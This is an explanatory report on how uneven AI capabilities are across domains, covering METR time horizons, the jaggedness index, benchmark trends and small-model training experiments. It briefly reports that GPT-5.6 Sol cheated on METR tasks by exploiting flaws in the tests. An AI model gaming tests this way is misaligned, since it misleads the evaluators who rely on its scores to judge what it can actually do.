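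### Nine benchmarks compared in July 2025

The original horizons covered software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to nine existing benchmarks, mostly by combining published AI scores with estimates of how long the questions take people. Some of these estimates were rough. For MATH, a set of competition questions, the researcher Thomas Kwa attempted some of the problems himself. For another maths contest, he estimated how contestants should divide three hours among the questions. Where only an overall score was public, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

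| Domain | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes, sometimes longer | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Not comparable: METR used time between failures | About 20 months |
| Understanding videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

The levels differed widely between domains. An AI system that could do an hour or two of programming could do only a minute or two of work with a mouse and screen. Inaccurate mouse clicks may have been part of the reason. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to them. Clicking errors may not explain the equally short horizon on WebArena, where agents can read the structure of a web page as text.

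Whether the unevenness between domains has grown or stayed the same depends on how it is measured. Suppose software has a horizon of 100 minutes and computer use has one of two minutes, and both double every four months. A year later the horizons are 800 and 16 minutes. The gap in minutes has grown eightfold, but the ratio is still 50, and computer use still reaches each level the same number of months after software did. METR put this delay, or catch-up lag, at about two years.

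Self-driving had a low growth rate compared with other domains. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months in software and every 20 months in driving, the ratio between the two doubles every five months. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential, meaning that progress wasn't visibly levelling off. But task length that doubles every 20 months is also growing exponentially, and it may still take a long time to reach a useful level.

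METR found large gaps between domains such as programming and computer use. In relative terms, the gaps were neither closing nor obviously widening. METR warns that any individual result is noisy, and the computer-use figures come from only two benchmarks.

### The figures for 2026

Horizons on software tasks have grown a lot since then. METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. Two months later, it estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In May 2026, it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

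These estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to over 20 hours, and the one for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. To find the limit of a model's ability, METR needs some tasks that the model fails, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones available, according to Understanding AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even an expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. Only five of the 228 tasks in this set take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with it. In June, METR (2026) also found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests.

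In November METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from an article in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Both figures fit the earlier record. Going from 50 minutes to 40 hours takes about five and a half doublings, and 20 months passed between the original paper and the update, which works out to about 3.6 months per doubling. But METR estimated how long the new tasks would take people, so "a working week" is a rough description.

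The same update included work that a program can't score. Models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. That rating is hard to reconcile with the staff finding none of the designs useful, unless a design can meet METR's bar without being useful.

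Designing evaluations is an ordinary part of AI research, so AI's weakness at it is more relevant to the last research tasks than its trouble with clock faces. Unfortunately, there is no time horizon or doubling time for evaluation design. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

METR doesn't appear to have repeated the full nine-benchmark comparison with 2026 models, and the other cross-domain evidence is patchy. *BRIDGE* (2026) combines several benchmarks and estimates that the leading models of early 2026 have a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about two hours, and an 80% chance for tasks of about 40 minutes. Both horizons are much shorter than METR's 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but the tasks and methods differ. *BRIDGE* also infers how long tasks take people from how well models do on them. This avoids much of the expense of timing people,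 but it could hide how uneven AI capabilities are, because a puzzle that people solve in seconds and models usually fail would be counted as a long task.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a newer test of computer use, compares difficulty for agents with the time a skilled person would need. Of the tasks that are hard for people, 76.3% are also hard for agents. But so are 44.4% of the tasks that people find easy. Length still matters, but agents also have trouble with perception and interaction in tasks of any length, so trends from software carry over only partly. (Scores on computer use have risen a great deal since 2025, which bears on whether profiles are becoming more even.)

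Even the gap between mathematics and programming depends on the model. The research group Epoch AI combines benchmarks into an index for each subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 points in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 in software engineering. Index points don't convert directly into hours, so these scores can't be used to update METR's table.

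### Equal lengths, unequal results

A horizon averages over tasks that may have little in common except how long they take. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and found that it succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between attempts on the remaining third.

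Chance can't explain this. If every task in the group had been a coin toss for GPT-5, it would have got the same result on all six tries for only about 3% of tasks, but it did so for about two-thirds. Six successes don't prove that a model will always succeed, since a model with a 90% success rate on a task would still succeed on all six tries about half the time. Even so, most of the variation was between tasks rather than between tries at the same task.

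AI capabilities are uneven even within software, among tasks of similar length that a program can score. Repeated attempts could help on the tasks where GPT-5's results varied, but the third of tasks that it always failed would need a better model or a person.

The same mixture complicates a popular explanation of why AI fails at long tasks. In 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, pointed out that METR's data roughly fit a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human. He later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that horizon curves can't show this. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant high risk per minute and the other half a constant low one. As tasks get longer, the agent soon fails nearly all the high-risk ones, and extra length then adds few failures. The average risk per minute appears to fall,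 though no task becomes less risky as the agent works on it. Running agents repeatedly on the same tasks can distinguish between these explanations.

### Horizons in dollars

Pass-or-fail scoring suits bug fixes better than research that aims to make something a bit faster. For such research, METR proposed an expenditure horizon in July 2026, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the human achieves more on larger ones.

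METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR used interviews with two prolific contributors and an AI model's estimates to work out that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human labour, or $2,500. It then let six AI models work on the problem with budgets of up to $10,000 each, including the cost of running experiments.

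GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, as their apparent gains disappeared when METR measured their solutions again. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300, while METR values all the human labour in the contest at about $250,000. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a solution about 1.5% faster than its starting point.

METR's explanation for the crossover is that agents can find only some kinds of improvement. They find these quickly and then run out, and a second run won't double the gain because it will mostly find the same ones. Lower efficiency at everything wouldn't explain the crossover, because agents would then be behind people at any budget. The contest fits METR's account reasonably well. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, largely by recombining a few settings, and the contest's maintainer described most of the agents' changes as fiddling with knobs.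 But GPT-5.5 also rebuilt how the program loads its training data, a change that resembles what human contributors do and that the maintainer liked best.

The expenditure horizon shows how uneven AI capabilities are within a real piece of AI research. The dollar amounts are uncertain because nobody knows exactly what a human improvement costs. If a 1% improvement by humans costs $1,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The measure also covers only agents working alone. A researcher who uses an agent to find the easy improvements and looks for the others without it might do better than either would alone.

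### How far to trust the lengths and trends

Doubling times are much more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were consistently too high or too low by as much as individual people's times differ, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

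An error that affected only long tasks would be more serious, because it would change the trend. Most of the longer tasks in METR's earlier sets had estimated times, not measured ones. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has pointed out that a consistent error in those estimates could distort how much progress appears to have sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which can't be confirmed or ruled out from the public data.

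Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. If 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, a model could gain almost four doublings with only a modest improvement. It is therefore risky to treat equal doubling times in two domains as equal progress, especially when the horizons are minutes in one and hours in the other.

In some domains, a task's length is the wrong measure of its difficulty. The older model Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos of under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 minutes to an hour. Extending that trend would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. But a person with a video player can skip to the relevant parts, so a question about a long video may take no more steps to answer than one about a short clip. METR therefore left video out of its main comparison.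 Success on freelance programming jobs was also unrelated to what the jobs paid, for reasons METR doesn't understand.

A horizon measured in one domain can be misleading about others. Ho reports a rough calculation by Tamay Besiroglu in which chess programs of the early 1990s would already have had horizons of hours or days, though nobody could have used them for a day's office work. Conversely, METR's list of limitations gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

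### Messy work and missing domains

METR's main horizons come from tasks that a program can score, and AI companies can train their models on almost any task of that kind. METR tries to make its tasks realistic, but they must all have this property, which makes progress easy. It has also found that agents do worse when the property is missing. In the original study, agents succeeded less often on "messier" tasks, which METR identified by counting features (Ho lists 16) such as a changing environment or a result that needs some human judgement to score. In later work, agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged their output as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

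METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced member of a project already has much of the context a task requires, so an eight-hour time horizon is not enough for an AI to replace that person for a day.

Reports from inside AI companies suggest that the tasks AI can complete in real work may be much shorter than benchmarks imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the lengths of task that models complete with 80% success in real work at OpenAI and Google with estimates derived from benchmarks. The benchmark estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. However, Naam extrapolated the benchmark estimates from Epoch AI's general index, and METR did not measure those horizons directly. Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks in real work may be impossible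 for anyone, which would lower the companies' figures. The exact multiples are therefore weak evidence, but METR's own results on messy tasks point in the same direction. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the benchmark trend would predict. If this continues, the task lengths AI can complete in real work are growing more slowly than those on benchmarks, as well as being shorter.

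METR acknowledged in 2025 that its nine-benchmark comparison could not show whether domains with short horizons generally catch up or stagnate, because computer use was almost its only example of one. Management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that none of the benchmarks test. Self-driving was the only domain for which METR used real-world performance instead of a benchmark, and it was the slowest to improve. It is one case, with its own physical and safety constraints, but it is a reason not to assume that the short doubling times of programming and mathematics will hold for work where feedback is slow or expensive.

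## Whether capability profiles have become more even across model generations

Since METR compared nine benchmarks in mid-2025, AI agents have overtaken people on the main test of computer use. Over the same period, AI went from failing most research-level mathematics questions to proving famous conjectures, so its strongest skills have improved too. Whether capability profiles have become more even depends on which of these improvements was larger and on how researchers measure them.

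### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues propose a single number for the spread, the jaggedness index. To calculate it, researchers first convert a model's score on each task into human standard deviations:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here xᵢ is the model's score on task i, μᵢ is the average human score, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of human scores, which measures how much people differ from one another. A z of +2 puts the model above about 98% of people, if human scores follow a bell curve. Researchers then clip extreme values. Anything above a limit C becomes C, and anything below −C becomes −C. Morris and colleagues use C = 3 as an example. The index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores z′ across all N tasks, where z̄′ is their mean:

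J = √[ (1/N) · Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

J is 0 for a model that is better than people, or worse, by the same margin on every task. It can't exceed C.

Morris and colleagues give an example using two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics competition for strong high-school students. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples.

| | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
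|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20, so z = +1.99 | 14.25, so z = +2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% (22.8) | 41%, so z = −1.02 | 75%, so z = +0.47 |
| Jaggedness index | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the mean lies halfway between the scores, so J is half the gap between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores are 3.01 apart and Gemini 3 Pro's are 1.82 apart. The newer model improved on both tasks, and its profile is more even because it gained about 1.5 standard deviations on the puzzles, its weaker task, and only 0.3 on the mathematics.

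Two tasks can illustrate the method but can't establish a trend, and choosing a different weak spot could reverse the result. On ClockBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 28.9%, against 90.7% for people. If human scores on that test have a standard deviation of no more than 20 points, both models fall below −3 standard deviations. Replacing the puzzles with clocks then makes J rise from 2.49 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2.64 for Gemini 3 Pro.

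The tests also limit how much J can change. Full marks on AIME 2025 are 2.50 standard deviations above the average contestant, and full marks on ARC-AGI-1 are 1.57 above the average person. Any model that gets everything right on both therefore has a J of 0.47, even if it can do much harder mathematics than the competition tests. The baselines also come from different groups. AIME contestants are already good at mathematics, so comparing the models with ordinary adults on both tests would have made both models look more jagged.

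Clipping causes a bigger problem. If a model scores +1 on one task and −1 on another, J is 1. If its successor scores +12 and +4, clipping turns both scores into +3 and J falls to 0, as if the successor were perfectly even. Without clipping, J rises to 4 because the gap between the two scores has grown from 2 to 8. The most useful fact is that the successor beats nearly everyone at a task its predecessor did badly, and J doesn't measure that with or without clipping.

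Morris and colleagues clip scores because one enormous strength could otherwise outweigh everything else, and because the human scale doesn't work for tasks that people can't do at all. They also mention the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that outliers affect less. They leave measuring real models on a wide range of tasks to later research, so for now the evidence consists of separate tests followed over time.

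### Computer use and unfamiliar puzzles

OSWorld tests computer use with 369 tasks in real desktop and web programs. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, computer science students complete about 72% of them, with a median time of roughly two minutes. The best AI score rose from about 12% to 66.3% in around a year and has kept rising. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which reproduces results from the benchmark's maintainers, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026 and the best agent at 90.2%. These later scores are for a corrected version of the test and the human figure is for the original, so the size of the lead is uncertain. But computer use, which METR put about two years behind programming, went from far below the human score to above it in less than two years.

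The ARC-AGI series shows the same pattern on a shorter timescale. ARC-AGI-1 came out in 2019, and ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind, came out in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98.5% on the first and 95.0% on the second. Smaller systems have improved too. In the ARC-AGI-2 competition, where entries must run offline, the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

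ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions, came out in March 2026. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest, at 0.37%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it has saved, and 99.9% with a setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves.

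The early ARC-AGI-3 scores understate what the models could do. The benchmark compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take and squares the ratio, so a solution that takes many more actions earns little credit. Reading a score of 0.4% as one level solved in 250 would make the models seem further behind than they were.

Even so, the outcome surprised ARC Prize, which built the test. It had predicted that AI would remain less efficient than people, needing far more trial and error even when it eventually succeeded. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The efficiency gap had disappeared in less than six months.

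### Simple counting and search

Weaknesses on simpler tasks have shrunk less evenly. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight kinds of task that economists use to measure how hard people work. The models saw each task as a picture of a web page and had 20 attempts at each kind of task.

The models now have little trouble with four of the chores. Averaged over all 23 models, accuracy was 100% for adding three numbers, 97.6% for finding the pair that sums to 10 in a grid of 16 numbers, and at least 90% for both decoding letters and continuing number sequences. But accuracy was only 27.2% for counting the zeros in a table of 150 digits, 25.0% for a small sudoku, and 37.0% for copying a string of nine slashes, brackets and similar characters.

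The averages include older and cheaper models. The best single-model scores were 85% on the zeros, 85% on the sudoku and 75% on the copying. Overall accuracy rose by 22 percentage points between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by 21 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Since every model was already near the maximum on half the tasks, most of those gains must have come from the other half.

The experiment's length limit may have made the weak half look worse. Belotti and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning and answer together and marked anything longer as wrong, so a model that could solve the sudoku by working at length may have reached the limit first. They also report no human scores, so the study is better at measuring changes between models than the gap with people.

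AI models still read clocks less well than humans, but they are catching up. Most of the rise in the best ClockBench score had happened by March 2026, when that score was 50.6%. Models remain weak at counting objects in pictures, as the HumanSightBench results show.

### The strongest areas rose as well

FrontierMath Tier 4 contains original problems that can take mathematicians hours or days. Stanford HAI puts the best score at near zero in 2024 and 31.3% at the end of 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to OpenAI. That leaves almost no room to measure further improvement on the test, but progress continued on problems without known answers. Mathematicians had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that bound to 240. GPT-6 Astra helped lower it to 186. The proof of the Riemann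 hypothesis followed in November.

Scores rose more slowly on TaxEval, which contains over 1,500 tax questions that experts have checked. In Stanford HAI's chart, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 74.5%, and the leader in early 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores 77.1%.

| Test | Earlier score | Latest score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Near 0% in 2024, 31.3% at the end of 2025 | 97.6% | No comparable figure |
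| OSWorld | About 12%, then 66.3% within 2025 | 90.2% | 72% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% in March 2026 | 99.9% with preserved reasoning | At least two people solved each game |
| ClockBench | 13.3% in 2025, 50.6% in March 2026 | 66.7% | About 90% |
| TaxEval | 74.5% for a 2024 model | 77.1% in early 2026 | No comparable figure |

Many scores in this table are approaching 100%, but that doesn't show that profiles are becoming more even. A higher score on one test than on another doesn't necessarily mean greater ability. At the end of 2025 the best score was higher on OSWorld than on FrontierMath, yet nobody would have said that AI was better at clicking through menus than at mathematics. Every fixed test also stops at 100%, so scores must eventually converge even if the abilities behind them don't.

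The clipped version of the jaggedness index, J, has probably fallen across model generations, because mathematics was already close to the upper limit while computer use and unfamiliar puzzles moved from below the human average to around or above it. The unclipped version has probably risen, because few if any people can match AI's best mathematics, while AI is still below the human level on some picture tasks. Both are guesses, since most of these tests don't come with a human standard deviation.

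### One generation on many tests

Tracking progress on famous benchmarks has a drawback, because AI companies notice them and may work on exactly the weaknesses they reveal. Giving two successive models the same long list of tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, provides a fuller picture.

Some of the largest gains were on tests that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on. It scored 0.19 out of 1 for transcribing printed string quartets, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84. Accuracy rose from 22.4% to 64.6% on scientific work in a command-line environment, and from 18.1% to 41.4% on automating business workflows. A low starting score leaves more room to improve, but scores barely rose on other tests with plenty of room: from 47.4% to 49.3% on medicinal chemistry, from 59.9% to 60.3% on a life-science benchmark, and from 47.4% to 50.0% on OpenAI's internal design tasks.

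A weak area can therefore improve sharply within one generation while another stays the same, and the starting score does little to predict which will happen. OpenAI chose the tests and created several of them, so they aren't a representative sample of tasks. It lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, but notes a changed setup only for the newer model, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

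### What larger models change

Successive generations differ in size, data, training and the software around them, so the trends above can't show which of these made profiles more or less even. Morris and colleagues hypothesise that additional or different initial training data might smooth a profile, while later training towards specific goals might make it more jagged.

An early example suggests that size alone doesn't make a model's capabilities even. Morris and colleagues cite the 2020 paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It handled complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. All 23 models that Belotti and colleagues tested did simple addition perfectly, but they also had far better training than GPT-3, so size can't explain all of the improvement.

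AI companies' more expensive models are usually larger. In *Artificial Effort*, the cheapest models averaged 58% to 60% and the best 82.5%. If all of them had full marks on the four easy chores, the cheapest would have averaged about 16% to 20% on the other four and the best 65%. The real figures will differ somewhat, but the better models are clearly more even on this small set. Larger models may simply gain on a test's harder tasks because they can't score any higher on the easy ones.

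On the business-school cases, by contrast, the much larger Claude Fable 5 did no better than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Comparing tiers is a poor way to test the effect of model size, because companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading models and often train small models on the outputs of large ones. A clean comparison would require training models of several sizes in the same way and testing them on a broad sample of tasks with human baselines. No company appears to have published such a comparison for its leading models.

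### What reasoning changes

Reasoning training rewards a model for reaching correct answers after working at length. Its effect on unevenness is hard to isolate, but some companies let users switch extended reasoning on and off within one model. The results below come from Stanford HAI's charts and, for ARC-AGI-3, from ARC Prize. MMMU consists of college-level questions with images, MortgageTax requires reading tax certificates, and Vibe Code Bench requires building complete web applications.

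| Test | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.1% | 83.0% |
| TaxEval | Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.3% | 74.9% |
| MortgageTax | Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 67.7% |
| MortgageTax | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.7% | 66.9% |
| Vibe Code Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 57% | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | GPT-6 Astra | 35.2% | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, preserved reasoning | GPT-6 Astra | 96.7% | 98.6% |

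The differences on the tax and mortgage tests are small enough to be noise. Only the games show a large gain, and only when the model can't keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. Even then, more reasoning didn't always help. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at its low setting, half its score with reasoning off. So long reasoning can widen the differences between tasks, because it helps a lot with some and very little with others.

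But these pairs can't measure the effect of reasoning training, because a model with extended reasoning switched off may still use what it learned from that training in its quick answers. The best comparison among released models is between the two Qwen 3-VL versions, which are the same size. But they may differ in more than reasoning training, and their ClockBench scores are weak evidence about the overall profile.

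On TaxEval, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which lacked the later models' reasoning training, scored 74.5%. The reasoning models o1, o3 and GPT-5.2 scored 74.3%, 74.6% and 75.8%. Over roughly the same period, the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score rose by about 30 points. This is another hint that reasoning training improved mathematics much more than professional judgement, making capability profiles more jagged.

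Another possible explanation for models from very different generations all scoring about 75% is that the remaining questions have faulty answers or unclear marking. Stanford HAI reports a review of nine other benchmarks in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% to 42%. Results on CaseLaw, a test on Canadian and American court decisions, are inconclusive too. GPT-4.1, which also lacked reasoning training, beat GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 by three to four points, but GPT-5.1 beat all three.

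Released models therefore don't allow a clean test of whether reasoning training makes profiles less even. Such a test would compare two copies of the same model, only one of which received the training, on a wide range of tasks. Some experiments on smaller models come closer to this.

### Whether new failures replace the old ones

A sceptic can accept the progress on OSWorld and ARC-AGI and still deny that capability profiles are becoming more even, because each time a weakness disappears, researchers publish a test that exposes another. After the first OSWorld became too easy, researchers released OSWorld 2.0, on which no model had fully completed more than about 20.6% of the tasks by mid-2026.

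Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) automated this search in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*. They trained one model to ask questions about photographs that a second model would get wrong. The questioner earned a reward only if a third model judged the question clear and answerable and the answer wrong. It earned more if the question differed from those that had already worked. As training went on, its questions moved to less noticeable objects and combined more skills. Even before training, one small target model answered 32.2% of the questioner's valid questions incorrectly.

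The experiment partly supports the sceptic, because fixed tests miss many failures that a determined search keeps finding. But the target models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Jain and colleagues kept each one unchanged while the questioner learned, so the search was uncovering weaknesses that already existed. Human judges also agreed with only 75% of the automatic verdicts they checked on whether an answer was wrong.

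The objection doesn't distinguish between newly discovered failures and new ones. If GPT-6 Astra fails a test that nobody gave to earlier models, the earlier models would usually have failed it too. So the total number of failures can shrink even if the list of known ones never does. For the total to hold steady, new models would have to lose abilities their predecessors had. This does happen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly worse than Sonnet 4.5 on the economists' chores, and GPT-5.2 was worse than GPT-4.1 on court decisions. But these losses are small compared with the gains on OSWorld or ARC-AGI-3.

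The best way to check would be to give every new test to old models as well, and OSWorld 2.0 comes close to this. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists partial scores, which give credit for unfinished work and are therefore much higher than the rates of full completion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 35.8%, GPT-5.5 scored 49.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9%, so the supposedly new weakness was worse in the older models. Part of the difference may come from extra steps, since Fable 5.1 had a limit of 500 and the other two probably had a lower one.

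It also matters whether the tasks models fail now are harder for people than the ones they failed before, because that would mean the models' weakest abilities are improving. In computer use, the newer tasks probably are harder. The first OSWorld had tasks that students finished in about two minutes, while *OSWorld 2.0* includes submitting a reimbursement claim and filling in an application for a student's visa document. GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on *OSWorld 2.0*. People's times on the new tasks would be better evidence, but the tasks are plainly longer.

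For ARC-AGI the answer is less clear, because the human scores on the first and third versions measure different things. People averaged 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1, while *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans can solve 100% of its games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the designers dropped or revised games that were too difficult and kept those that at least two people had beaten independently. Ten people tried each game, according to an extract from the technical report posted on Elektrine, so a game could count as solvable even if eight of them failed it. The typical person's score is therefore below 100%, possibly well below, and the newer test may be harder for people than the first one.

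However, in HumanSightBench and Humanity's Sixth Sense, both from 2026, models still fail many picture questions that nearly everyone gets right, so testers in this area haven't had to move on to tasks that people find hard. For everyday questions in general, testers have had to make tests stricter by requiring the right answer every time, as in Humanity's First Exam.

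## Why capability is uneven: training experiments and proposed causes

How long a weakness lasts depends on its cause. GPT-5.6 Sol's low initial scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games came largely from its settings, and a company can fix that kind of problem in months. If a model is weak at a task because nobody knows how to score it, the weakness may last for years. Test scores alone don't show which kind of weakness a model has.

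The causes of uneven capability are hard to study in leading models because companies keep their training data secret and retraining such a model to test one idea would cost too much. Researchers can instead train a small model on a task they understand completely and see where it fails.

### A network that is almost perfect on average

In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained networks of about 40,000 parameters on an artificial game. In each round, the network is given a board with four weights spread across five slots. Only the total weight in slot 1 affects a hidden switch. A high total turns the switch on, a low total turns it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. The switch then sets the odds of a low, middling or high total on the next board: 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 when it is off, and 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 when it is on. The network has to read slot 1 and keep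 track of the switch to predict these odds, but training scored only the prediction.

On ordinary sequences of boards, the three networks had an average error of 0.0003 bits or less, against a pass mark of 0.01. A predictor that knew the current board but had no memory had an error of 0.0135. Tsiokos then built 576 sequences that began with a high or low board, followed by up to eight middling ones. The error on these was half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities. The pass mark was 0.02, but each network's worst error was between 0.250 and 0.256. The two sets of odds are exactly 0.25 apart, so at its worst a network was about as wrong as if it had used the odds for the wrong switch setting.

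An average can hide such failures because the inputs that cause them are rare. For example, eight middling boards in a row come up about once in 65,000 tries. In a later experiment, Tsiokos added sequences like this to the training data. The worst errors were smaller, but none of the nine networks passed.

Tsiokos also examined the networks with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from a network's internal state. After training, a probe could read the slot 1 total on 97% to 98% of boards. For the other four slots, which the prediction never needs, probe accuracy fell from 24–37% before training to 5–10% after. Even slot 1 was unreliable near the two cutoffs, where nearly all of the networks' misclassified boards fell.

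Other networks also learned to output the totals. Connecting that output to the prediction cut the number of misread boards by a factor of 1.3 to 17, so part of the problem was that information the network had already computed wasn't reaching the prediction. Later training could also destroy a skill. Tsiokos took a network that computed the totals perfectly in 1,555 test cases and trained it on the prediction alone. After a single update, three runs got only 393, 5 and 518 of the cases right. More examples won't necessarily fix problems like these. Tsiokos couldn't explain some of the failures, including 19 of the 42 bad sequences examined in detail.

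### A puzzle solver that fails the easiest puzzles

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia generated a million random boards and had an algorithm solve each one. Each solution became a string of symbols: 16 for the starting board, one for each tile moved, and a full stop at the end. The model learned to predict the next symbol.

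The model solved all but two of 3,000 new boards, and on 2,996 of them it played exactly the moves the algorithm would have played. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards. Bhatia then gave it a board that was one move from the solution. It made a few moves, then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

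Bhatia attributes this to the absence of easy boards from the training data. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million boards would most likely include none. But every solution passes through a board one move from the end, so the model had seen the right last move a million times, always after a long run of moves. What it learned about finishing the game evidently didn't carry over to the same position written out as a starting board.

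Adding easy boards to the training data would probably fix this, and a program could generate them in seconds. But somebody has to notice the gap first, and a test on random boards would never reveal it.

### How far small models support claims about large ones

The two experiments show that ordinary training can produce very high average accuracy together with absurd failures. They don't establish how much of the unevenness in GPT-6 Astra or Claude arises in the same way, and Tsiokos leaves that for others to test. Bhatia's model was trained only on solutions to well-scrambled boards, whereas a leading model has been trained on explanations of the puzzle and can write a program to solve it.

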